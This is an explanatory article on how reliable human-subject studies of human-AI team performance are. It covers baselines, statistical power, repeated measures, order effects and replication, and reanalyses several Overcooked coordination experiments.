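# How reliable are human-subject studies of human-AI team performance?

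## What the experiments measure and how they can mislead

In human-subject studies of human-AI team performance, volunteers do a task alongside an AI system, or with its help, while researchers record how well the two do together. The settings range from cooperative video games to office work and safety trials. Companies cite these studies when they claim that an assistant makes people more productive. Safety researchers need them to find out whether a person can catch an AI system's mistakes, or whether a chatbot gives a novice a dangerous skill. Tests of the software alone cannot answer these questions because the results also depend on the people using it.

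A finding about human-AI team performance is reliable if other researchers would get the same result with new volunteers. It is more useful if it also holds for other AI systems and for people who have had time to get used to them. Long before anyone ran a trial with a chatbot, psychologists and medical statisticians had described most of the ways an experiment can fail to meet these standards. Others are particular to AI, mainly because chance also shapes the AI partner and because software can pose as the human participant.

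### The team score and its baselines

The basic measurement is the team score, the result that a person and an AI system achieve together on a task. It may be a share of correct diagnoses, points in a game or minutes spent on a job. A team score means little without a baseline, which can be the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name two of these comparisons. A team shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

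A team can do better than people working alone but worse than the AI system alone. In an invented example, inspectors judge whether each of 100 photographs of concrete shows a dangerous crack. Alone, they get 70 right, and the AI system alone gets 85 right. When the inspectors see the system's answer before giving their own, they overrule it on 15 photographs. They correct 5 wrong answers this way but change 10 right answers to wrong ones, so the team gets 85 + 5 − 10 = 80 right.

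| Baseline | Baseline score | Team score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 80 | +10 (augmentation) |
| AI alone | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| Better of the two | 85 | 80 | −5 (no synergy) |

If the inspectors had overruled the system only on the 5 photographs it got wrong, the team would have scored 90 and shown synergy as well.

The right baseline depends on the decision at hand. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, augmentation is a sensible target where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If an inspector must sign the report anyway, 80 beats 70 and the system is worth having. If the system could work unattended, the inspector costs 5 correct answers in every 100. Someone who wants to know whether human oversight improves on the machine should look at the AI-alone row. (Taking the better of two measured scores as the baseline also introduces a bias of its own.)

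Safety trials often use a variant of the person-alone baseline, in which people work without AI but with ordinary resources, such as a search engine and textbooks. Uplift is how much better people do with AI help than in this baseline, so it depends heavily on which resources the comparison group has. If novices complete 40% of a task with no resources, 60% with the web and 65% with a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is 5 points, but a researcher who denied the comparison group the web would report 25.

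The statistics of these comparisons differ too. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight or nine participants worked both with and without the AI, and the researchers subtracted each person's solo score from the same person's team score. To compare the team with the AI, they subtracted the same AI score from every team score. This is common and convenient, but it leaves out one source of error, because the AI would have scored somewhat differently on another set of cases.

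### Software partners and stand-ins for people

Much of the research on cooperation uses games in which an AI agent (a program that chooses actions) shares a goal and a score with its partner. These agents usually learn by playing with copies of themselves. An agent's score when paired with a copy of itself, called its self-play score, can be badly misleading about how it would do with any other partner.

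Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. An agent trained with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine full-value levers, perhaps the fourth, and earns 1 point every time. An agent from a separate training run may settle on the seventh. Each has a perfect self-play score, but together they earn nothing. Over many such pairs the average score is about 0.11, because two agents choose the same lever one time in nine. With a stranger, the sensible choice is the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play never leads an agent to it.

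An agent's cross-play score is what it scores with separately trained AI partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. Researchers train several agents and record the score for each pairing in a grid, with the first player in the rows and the second in the columns. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. If the diagonal averages 20 points and the other cells average 6, the agents depend heavily on private conventions from their own training.

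Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practicing together first. In its pure form, according to Hu and colleagues, neither side has time to adjust its strategy. Cross-play is the standard test, but some versions are stricter than others. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play with partners from the same training method, which differ only in their random starting numbers, from cross-play with partners from other methods.

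Neither kind of test involves people. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes zero-shot coordination as a key benchmark for human-AI coordination, and it is at least a harder test than self-play. But Hu and colleagues assume that the partners were designed for the zero-shot setting and that the levers have no labels. Two people facing ten real levers would see which ones were at the ends, and might well choose the same end lever without any training. An agent can coordinate well with unfamiliar software and poorly with unfamiliar people, or the reverse.

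Because recruiting people is slow and expensive, researchers often test game-playing agents with a human proxy, a program trained on human data that stands in for a person. One way to make a proxy is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict what people did in recorded play, then letting it act. Hu and colleagues observe that if such predictions were accurate, coordinating with people would reduce to finding the best reply to the predicted behaviour. Accurate prediction is difficult because a clone has only the recorded situations to learn from, and a clone with fixed behaviour does not adapt to its partner over a few rounds, as a person does.

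The equivalent for chatbots is the simulated user, a language model told to act as the person in a test of another AI system. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that reruns published studies with language models in place of human participants. They recommend it for trying out a procedure and finding faults before recruitment starts, but state that such runs "do not replace human evidence for claims about people". One reason is that simulated answers change with details that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompt and the order of the answer options.

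### Different groups, or the same people twice

To test whether people do better with agent A or agent B, a researcher can assign each person to one agent and compare the two groups (a between-participant design), or have everyone work with both agents and compare each person's results with the two agents (a within-participant design).

The between-participant version needs random assignment, for instance by coin flip, to spread skilled and unskilled players evenly across the groups. Hars (2025) points out in the textbook chapter *Experimental Design* that chance can still leave one group older or more motivated than the other, and that this matters less as samples grow. The within-participant version avoids the problem because the same people play with both agents. A player's quickness affects both results, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

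The saving in participants can be large. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that a difference of 0.4 standard deviations calls for two groups of 100 people in a between-participant design and one group of 52 in a within-participant design. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.) The second number assumes that a person's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5. In general a difference of d standard deviations between conditions becomes

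d / √(2(1 − r))

when researchers work with each person's own difference, where r is that correlation. At r = 0.8 the 0.4 grows to 0.63, and about 22 people suffice. At r = 0.2 it shrinks to 0.32, and the study needs roughly 80.

A single experiment can therefore be strong on one question and weak on another. *Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model tool for behaviour change, had 54 participants. This gave it a good chance of detecting a change within individuals of at least 0.39 standard deviations, but a difference between the two groups had to be at least 0.78 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

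### Power, and why weak studies exaggerate

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study detects an effect when its result is statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, proposed 80% as a reasonable target for power. He also suggested calling a difference between two groups small at 0.2 standard deviations, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

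The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a made-up game. Scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and an AI helper truly adds 5 points, a medium effect. A researcher puts 20 people in the group with the helper and 20 in the group without. The measured difference between the groups will vary from one run of the experiment to the next, with a standard error of

10 × √(2/20) ≈ 3.2 points.

With groups of this size, a difference must be about twice its standard error, or roughly 6.4 points, to reach significance. The true effect is 5 points, so a run reaches significance only when chance inflates the observed difference. The textbook section *Additional Considerations* gives the power of this design as 0.34, or about one chance in three. With 64 people per group, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the threshold to 3.5, and four runs in five reach significance. For a small effect,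 Cohen gives a required sample of 393 people per group.

Many studies of people and computers are far below these numbers. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey by Caine, who found a median of 20 participants in total in user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), with 10 people in each group, reports power of about 47%, but that figure assumes the true effect is as large as the one the study observed, 0.89 standard deviations. Groups of 10 have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a medium effect. Some studies do plan for larger groups. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) calculated that it needed 130 people per group to detect an effect of 0.35, and aimed for 150.

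Low power makes studies miss real effects, so a non-significant result from a small study is poor evidence that there is no effect. Low power also tends to exaggerate the gains that do reach significance. In the game with 20 people per group, the true gain is 5 points, but only estimates of about 6.4 points or more in the helper's favour are significant. The significant gains average about 8.5 points, some 70% too high, even though nobody has made a mistake or cheated. With 64 people per group, they average 5.6 points.

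*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026) measured this exaggeration by simulating very large numbers of trials with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations. At 80% power, the significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 1.13 on average. The factor rose to 1.55 at 40% power, 1.78 at 30% and 2.86 at 10%. Below 30% power, fewer than 5% of the significant positive estimates were within 25% of the true effect.

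A researcher who gets a significant result from a tiny study also gets an inflated estimate of the effect. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this the "winner's curse" and treats it as a fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong because it showed up in such a small study. Publication makes the problem worse, since journals prefer significant results and researchers leave many of the others unsubmitted.

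Some statistically significant results occur when there is no real effect. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines 1,000 tests, of which only 100 concern a real effect. At 80% power, researchers find 80 of the real effects, while 5% of the other 900 tests, or 45, come out significant by chance. So 45 of the 125 discoveries, or 36%, are false. At the power of the 20-per-group design, researchers would make only 34 true discoveries and the same 45 false ones. The 10% share of real effects is an assumption, and nobody knows the right figure for research on human-AI teams. If half of the tested effects were real, about 13% of discoveries at that lower power would be false.

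### Repeated rounds and effective sample size

Experiments with games and quizzes tend to collect many scores from each person, and reports sometimes emphasise the total number of scores. If 60 people play five rounds each, the resulting 300 scores carry less information than one score each from 300 people, because a good player is likely to be good in all five rounds.

Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that repeated measurements of the same people are worth:

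effective sample size = observations / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of measurements per person and ρ is the correlation between measurements of the same person. With ρ = 0.5, the example gives 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 300 / 3 = 100. An analyst who treats the 300 scores as independent will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and find statistically significant results far too often.

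The formula comes from research on groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the same denominator, the "design effect", for students who share a seminar. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines ρ as the proportion of the total variation that lies between groups. When each group is one person's set of scores, ρ is the proportion that comes from lasting differences between people. The 300 scores are equivalent to 300 independent scores if ρ is 0, but to only 60 if ρ is 1, because each participant's later scores then repeat the first.

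The benefit of extra rounds therefore shrinks quickly. Twenty rounds from each of the 60 people would give 1,200 scores with an effective size of 114, and more rounds could never raise it above 120. Doubling the number of people would double the effective size. In a medical example, *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* describes 13 measurements per child with a correlation of 0.57, which by the formula are equivalent to fewer than two independent measurements.

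The formula assumes the same correlation between any two rounds, although neighbouring rounds are often more alike than distant ones. It is also meant for comparisons in which each person stays in one condition. When people experience both conditions, the correlation makes the comparison more precise, because whatever a person's scores have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A simple and cautious alternative to the formula is to count each participant once, however many observations they provide. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), in which each participant made several choices between two responses, used its 34 participants rather than the individual choices as the independent units when judging whether the sample was large enough.

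### The AI agents are a sample too

A researcher who wants to show that training method A produces better teammates than method B may train one agent with each and recruit 200 people to play with them. This gives a quite precise estimate of the difference between those two agents, but much weaker evidence about the methods, because each method is represented by only one agent.

An agent starts from random numbers and learns from partly random experience, so two runs of the same training method can produce agents with different habits. If average team scores vary between agents from the same method with a standard deviation of 10 points, then the scores for one agent from each of two equally good methods will typically differ by roughly 14 points (10 × √2). Recruiting more people does not reduce this difference, but testing eight agents per method reduces it to 5 points. When a study makes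 claims about a class of agents, the number of agents can therefore limit its precision more than the number of people does.

Wolski and colleagues came across a case of this in an experiment without human participants. They trained eight agents for each of 22 versions of one method and kept the 11 versions that played competently. In one of those, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. A researcher who trained only two agents could have gotten two weak ones or none, and those results could have led to opposite conclusions about the version.

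Pairing every agent with every other adds pairs but not agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and if three of the agents are weak, 18 of the pairs include at least one of them. Because pairs that share an agent are not independent, Wolski and colleagues calculated their margins of error from a scheme in which each agent enters only one pairing per version.

Chatbot studies have a similar limit. A trial of one model, with one set of instructions and one interface, tests only that product. Whether its result extends to AI assistants in general depends on how much they differ. A trial of a single assistant cannot measure those differences, however many volunteers take part.

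### Learning, order and carry-over

A learning effect is a change in performance caused by practice with the task, the tool or the partner. Fatigue changes performance in the opposite direction. In a within-participant study, either can be mistaken for a difference between conditions.

The order in which people play with two equally good agents can make one look better than the other. For example, people might score 50 in their first session with either agent and gain 10 points from practice in the second. If everyone plays with A first, A averages 50 and B averages 60. If a random half starts with B instead, each agent gets 50 from half the players and 60 from the other half, so both average 55.

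Hars recommends having equal numbers of people in every possible order of partners, which methodologists call counterbalancing. This soon becomes unwieldy, because two partners can be ordered in 2 ways, four in 24 and five in 120. A study with 60 people and four partners would have two or three people in each order.

A more serious limit of random order is that it removes the false difference only when a session with either partner changes later scores by the same amount. *The Problem of Carryover Effects* calls this kind of carry-over "symmetric". Suppose instead that newcomers score 50 with either agent, but agent A plays in a very regular pattern, and people who play with it learn to wait for their turn, a habit that happens to suit agent B. After a session with A, people gain 20 points with B; after a session with B, they gain only 4 with A. Agent A then averages (50 + 54) / 2 = 52 and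 agent B averages (50 + 70) / 2 = 60. B comes out 8 points ahead even though the order was random and everyone followed the protocol. The glossary of *Research Methods in Psychology* lists this problem as differential transfer.

Researchers can look for carryover between sessions by analysing each order separately. They can also discard everything after the first session, which leaves a comparison between groups that is free of carryover. But a study of 60 people then compares 30 with 30 and has less than an even chance of detecting a medium effect. In a game study, the first session is also the only one that tests zero-shot coordination, because by the fifth round the person has already played with the agent.

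Between-participant designs avoid carry-over from one condition to another, but participants still learn during the session. If people with a new AI tool start 5 points behind the comparison group because the tool is unfamiliar, and finish 5 points ahead, the session average may well show no difference. Someone who wants to know how the tool will perform after a month of use needs the scores in the order they were recorded, and preferably a longer study.

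### Direct and conceptual replication

Repeating a study is one remedy for several of these problems. A direct replication uses the same method with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different method, task or system. For example, if inspectors reviewing photographs did better with an AI system that explained its answers, a direct replication would show the same photographs and explanations to new inspectors. A conceptual replication might test whether explanations help accountants check invoices.

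A direct replication checks whether the first result was a chance effect of who took part. A successful conceptual replication shows that the claim holds in more than one set-up. A failed one is harder to interpret, because the claim may be wrong or the change of task, such as from concrete to invoices, may have changed the result.

If a company has withdrawn or altered the AI model used in a study, nobody can repeat that study exactly. A rerun with the successor model is a conceptual replication, whatever its title. A rerun with simulated participants isn't a direct replication either, because it doesn't test new people.

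Psychologists learned how much direct replication matters from large joint projects. Liu and colleagues date the main wave to 2011–2018, with efforts such as Many Labs and, in human-computer interaction, RepliCHI. Brysbaert reports that in one replication of 28 published findings, the average effect was 0.15 standard deviations, against 0.6 in the original studies. He also notes that a result just under the 5% threshold has about a 50% chance of recurring in an identical study, not the 95% many researchers assume. In the game with 20 people per group, if the true gain were exactly 6.4 points, just enough for significance, repeated runs would scatter evenly around it and half would fall short. Since significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the effect, the true gain is probably lower and the chance of a successful replication smaller.

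A replication can be too small if it is planned around an inflated estimate. A team that assumes the inflated 8.5-point gain is accurate will calculate that 23 people per group are enough for 80% power. Because the true gain is 5 points, the replication's power is actually below 40%, and it will probably fail to detect the effect. Brysbaert advises planning for the smallest effect of interest, whatever the earlier study reported. If that is 5 points in this game, the replication needs 64 people per group.

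## Overcooked in 2019: scores with copies, with a simulated human and with people

Much of the evidence that self-play scores mislead goes back to an experiment by Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained agents on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* and measured how the agents scored with copies of themselves, with a simulated human and with 60 people. In simulation, an agent trained with a model of human play was a much better partner than the others. Its lead was smaller with people, and the statistical evidence for that lead is weaker than it first appears.

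The experiment was a response to the success of self-play in competitive games such as Go and Dota, where agents that had trained with other agents performed impressively against human experts. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent can plan for its opponent's best reply, and it does better than planned if the opponent makes a mistake. In their example, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, an agent that assumes perfect play can do badly if its partner makes a mistake. In their example, the agent aims for a shared reward of 8 but gets 1, the worst result available, because its partner takes the wrong turn.

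### The kitchen, the agents and the proxy

Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. (Each player makes one move per timestep.) A test game lasts 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups.

The five kitchens, or layouts, call for different kinds of coordination. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. Coordination Ring is a loop, and cooks who go round it in opposite directions block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter is more efficient but less obvious than carrying them around it.

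The three main agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as feedback. The researchers trained a separate version of each agent for every layout. The self-play agent practised with a copy of itself. The population-based agent came from a group of three that practised with one another, and the training program repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest. The human-aware agent practised with a model of a person, made by behaviour cloning. In most layouts it started in self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that began with a competent clone tended to let it earn all the points.

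The clones learned from recorded games between pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that ended early or scored below a cut-off, set at roughly what one person could earn alone. For Cramped Room, the cut-off was 220 points in about 1,200 timesteps. They kept between 15 and 17 games for each layout except Forced Coordination, which had 12.

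They then randomly split each layout's games in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone became the human-aware agent's training partner, and the other became the human proxy for the test. Each proxy is therefore based on about eight games between reasonably competent pairs. The researchers trained five versions of each clone and chose one by hand, aiming for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner. They also made clones move at random after being stuck in one place for three timesteps. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts, but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

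Researchers still use these recordings. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built their human proxies from the 2019 data. The proxy they used to test their agents was built from at most five games per layout.

### Results with the proxy

The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with copies of themselves. With the proxy, they struggled to match even the cloned training partner, which had not been trained to earn points. The human-aware agent scored much higher than either.

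Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy to see how high a well-prepared partner could score. The self-play agents did much worse than this agent, so the proxy's poor play explains only part of their low scores.

A planning program also scored far lower with the proxy than with itself in the two layouts where the computation was feasible. After every move, it worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks and carried out its own part. Much of the loss seemed to come from the proxy moving more slowly than planned. A planner that could predict the proxy exactly did well, but one that based its predictions on the other clone often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, even though both clones came from the same set of recordings.

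The simulation favoured the human-aware agent, because its training partner and the proxy had learned by the same method from similar games. Carroll and colleagues say that the two clones are very likely more alike than the clone and a real person. Each layout also had only one proxy, so averaging over 100 games and five training runs of each agent gives a precise score with that proxy but doesn't show how much scores would vary from person to person.

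### Results with 60 people

The researchers then recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers, aged 20 to 59, who each played all five layouts with just one of the three kinds of agent. People with the human-aware agent scored higher than the other groups in three layouts. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of human play, they scored about as well as the better of the other two groups.

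Carroll and colleagues compared the groups across all layouts using an analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. They reported F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent did significantly better than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based agent (p < 0.01). The evidence for individual layouts was weaker. In the NeurIPS reviews of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), one referee noted that the error bars in the submitted version overlapped in all but two layouts.

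Carroll and colleagues suggest that the lead was smaller than in simulation because people adapt to a rigid partner and the simulated human does not. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the serving counter by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, so people could learn to keep that route clear. In Coordination Ring, it usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the task and kept colliding with people until they moved out of its way. Adapting helps less with the human-aware agent, which already fits better with what people do.

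This explanation is plausible, but the authors call it a guess, and adaptation was not the only difference between the two tests. With people, the human-aware agent no longer had a test partner that closely resembled its training partner. The researchers also improved the training settings and updated the simulation results after the user study, but they did not repeat the study with people. Some of the difference between the published scores with the proxy and with people may therefore be due to different versions of the agents.

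A better test of adaptation would track scores over time. If people learn to work around a self-play agent, their scores should rise faster with it than with the human-aware agent. The study's fixed layout order makes this comparison difficult, and led another NeurIPS referee to raise the possibility of learning effects. The order does not favor any of the three agents overall, since all groups followed it. But a person's fifth layout differs from the first in both its design and the person's practice, so the study cannot separate the effects of layout and practice.

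### Counting people instead of games

The second number in F(2,224) is the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating chance variation. With 60 people in three groups, it would be 57 if each person counted once. A value of 224 suggests that the analysis treated about 230 games, roughly four per person, as independent. The analysis adjusted for the layout and for "player index", which presumably means which of the two cooks the person controlled. Neither adjustment accounts for some people being better at the game than others.

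With four games per person, the effective-sample-size formula reduces F by a factor of about 1 + 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation between games by the same person. Carroll and colleagues do not report ρ, so the values below are only illustrations. With 57 residual degrees of freedom, F must exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Assumed correlation between a person's games | Corrected F | Significant at 5%? |
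|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in the published test) | 6.49 | yes |
| 0.3 | 6.49 / 1.9 ≈ 3.4 | yes, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 6.49 / 2.5 ≈ 2.6 | no |

The result stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.35. A correlation of that size would not be surprising in a video game that only some people have played before. Experience with *Overcooked* does seem to matter. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports tests of newer agents with 40 people. Scores were lower with people than between AI agents, which the paper attributes to differences in experience with the game.

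The result also depends on which games the analysis includes. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games: 15 with the population-based agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people seemed more interested in testing the AI than in cooking, for instance by getting in its way. There are reasons to leave such games out, and the numbers removed are similar across the groups. But the researchers chose the games by hand after inspecting the data, and a frustrating partner could itself make someone stop cooperating.

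The paper also reports the analysis with these games included, which gives F(2,250) = 4.10. The degrees of freedom rise by only 26, and the paper does not explain why. It gives p < 0.01, but an F of 4.10 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to p ≈ 0.018. The human-aware agent's advantage over the self-play agent is no longer significant (p = 0.06). If the correction for repeated games is also applied, a correlation of only about 0.1 is enough to make the overall result non-significant.

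The user study therefore gives some evidence that people did better with the human-aware agent than with the population-based one, since that difference remained when the excluded games were put back. The evidence that people did better with it than with the self-play agent is weak. These results don't show that the agents were equally good partners, because a study with about 20 people per group would probably have missed a medium-sized difference.

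### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues also considered that practice with a clone might help because a clone behaves more erratically than a trained agent, which exposes its partner to a wider range of situations. If that is why it helps, the clone does not need to resemble a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, because population-based training should also have made agents more robust, and because the planner could handle any situation and still did badly with the proxy. But they did not rule it out, and proposed testing it by training a single agent on many different kitchens.

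In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) revived the idea with a different experiment. They distinguish partners whose conventions clash from partners who merely create unfamiliar situations. In the lever game from Hu and colleagues, the partners' conventions clash, and no amount of varied practice would resolve that.

Gessler and colleagues use a button game to illustrate the other kind of failure. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb lights up and has to name the animal. He could get it right with any partner by checking whether the number is even or odd. But if he has trained with an Alice who always presses the same button, he has seen only two of the bulbs and fails when another one lights up. In this game, training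 with all the bulbs solves the problem.

To find out which kind of failure *Overcooked* produces, the researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with more varied starting states. For the second group, they had all ten agents play with one another and saved every tenth state of the game, including the positions of the cooks and the contents of the pots. Each agent then practised from states drawn at random from this collection. They repeated the procedure ten times during training. Both groups had the same total amount of practice, and every agent trained only with copies of itself.

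The average scores for the two groups were as follows. The gap is the difference between self-play and cross-play before rounding.

| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
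| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Varied starts remove nearly all of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. The result is less clear in Coordination Ring, where the average cross-play score more than doubled but self-play scores also rose, and 60% of the original gap remains. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap is mostly due to poor state coverage, meaning that agents meet too narrow a range of situations in training. This explanation fits the Forced Coordination results very well but the Coordination Ring results only partly.

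Their method also makes the test somewhat easier for the agents. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as one another's test partners, so each agent had already practised in situations that those partners create. Testing the agents with new partners would be stricter.

Clashing conventions probably explain some of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring. Zhang and colleagues examined self-play agents that had trained on a wide variety of generated kitchens but still had no common rule for which way to go. From the same position in this layout, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

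Gessler and colleagues themselves show that state coverage is no general cure. They designed new kitchens in which some information, such as the recipe to cook, is hidden from one of the players, so the players have to communicate. In one of these, agents trained with varied starts averaged 161 points with copies of themselves and −55 with one another. (Scores can fall below zero because delivering the wrong soup costs points.)

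The 2025 results change the explanation for what happened in 2019. Carroll and colleagues took their findings as a reason to use models of human behaviour in training. If many of the failures came from unfamiliar situations, part of the benefit of training with these models may have come from practice with an erratic partner, and agents might get that part without any human data. The warning about self-play scores still holds, because in three of the five layouts ordinary agents scored far less with separately trained partners than with copies of themselves.

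But Gessler and colleagues did not run an experiment with people. In Cramped Room, their ordinary self-play agents had almost no gap, at 259 points against 257, yet people in the 2019 study scored less in that layout with the self-play agent than with the human-aware one. The two studies used different agents, so the comparison is only suggestive. When Gessler and colleagues tried the publicly available 2019 agents in Cramped Room, a person could easily disrupt them, for example by leaving plates on several counters. The agents would then stand still in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. A partner trained to score points is unlikely to leave plates scattered, so cross-play can easily miss this weakness.

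Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, which is the closest test of the idea with people. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, they trained agents in self-play on a vast number of generated kitchens and recruited 80 people to play with them in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. People scored higher with these agents than with ordinary self-play agents, even though the new agents had never trained on either layout. People scored highest with agents trained by a method called E3T, which trains an agent on the test layout with a partner that sometimes acts at random.

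## Overcooked after 2019: a series of studies that each report a better partner

In *Overcooked* studies after 2019, researchers typically propose a new way to train a cooking partner, train a few rival agents for comparison, recruit people to play with them, and report that the new agent does best. These studies have repeatedly found that agents trained only with copies of themselves make poor partners for people. The claim that a particular new method makes the best partner has held up much less well when other researchers trained the agents.

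### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, set out to beat the 2019 human-aware agent without using recordings of human play. They reasoned that a good partner needs practice with players who differ in habits and skill, and that software can provide such players.

Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two steps. First, 32 agents learn the game separately in self-play, starting from different random numbers. The researchers keep three versions of each: the untrained agent, the agent at half its final score, and the finished agent. Agents from separate runs develop different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the three versions of each agent differ in skill. In the second step, a new agent practises with all 96 partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

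Training with the unfinished versions made a large difference. With a human proxy, the Fictitious Co-Play agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with finished partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the number of training runs from 4 to 32 raised the average with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 runs raised it only to 10.8.

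For the test with people, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 US residents through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, with the agents and kitchens in random order. The study compared Fictitious Co-Play with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, a human-aware agent built with the 2019 method, and the version of Fictitious Co-Play without unfinished partners. People earned 10 cents per soup, so the average bonus of $6.74 corresponds to about 3.4 soups per game.

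People scored higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other agent tested (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The published t statistics imply a lead of about 0.5 standard deviations over the human-aware agent and 0.8 over the self-play agent. The standard deviation here measures how much one person's scores vary from game to game.

The results for preferences were less clear. After every two games, people said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over each rival, but the result against the human-aware agent was barely significant (p = 0.047) and would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. They also preferred the human-aware agent to the population-trained one (p = 0.003), even though their scores with the two were about the same.

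### How far it repeats the 2019 result

The 2019 analysis treated games by the same person as independent. Strouse and colleagues included a term for each participant, and because everyone played with every type of agent, differences in general skill largely cancel out. The degrees of freedom in their main comparison correspond to 16 games from each of 114 people, so the unit of analysis is still the game. They apparently excluded no participants from the analysis.

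This does not account for the possibility that some people play especially well with a particular agent, which would make their games with it resemble one another. Each person played about four games with each agent, so in the worst case those four games carry no more information than one, and the t statistics shrink by half. The t statistic for the lead over the human-aware agent would then fall from 7.8 to 3.9, which is still well beyond chance.

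The human-aware agent in turn beat the self-play agent by roughly 0.3 standard deviations (t = 4.5, p < 0.001). The 2019 evidence for this comparison was weak, which is unsurprising because a study with 20 people per group would often miss an effect of this size. The new result would lose significance only if a person's games with the same agent correlated at about 0.67 or more after allowing for general skill, which seems unlikely.

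Strouse and colleagues rebuilt the game, slowed it from 6.7 to 5 moves per second, used a different learning algorithm, and trained one agent for all five kitchens instead of one per kitchen. They also had less human data to clone, with five recorded games per kitchen split between the training partner and the proxy. The human-aware agent still outperformed self-play despite these changes, which makes the finding more convincing than a direct replication would have.

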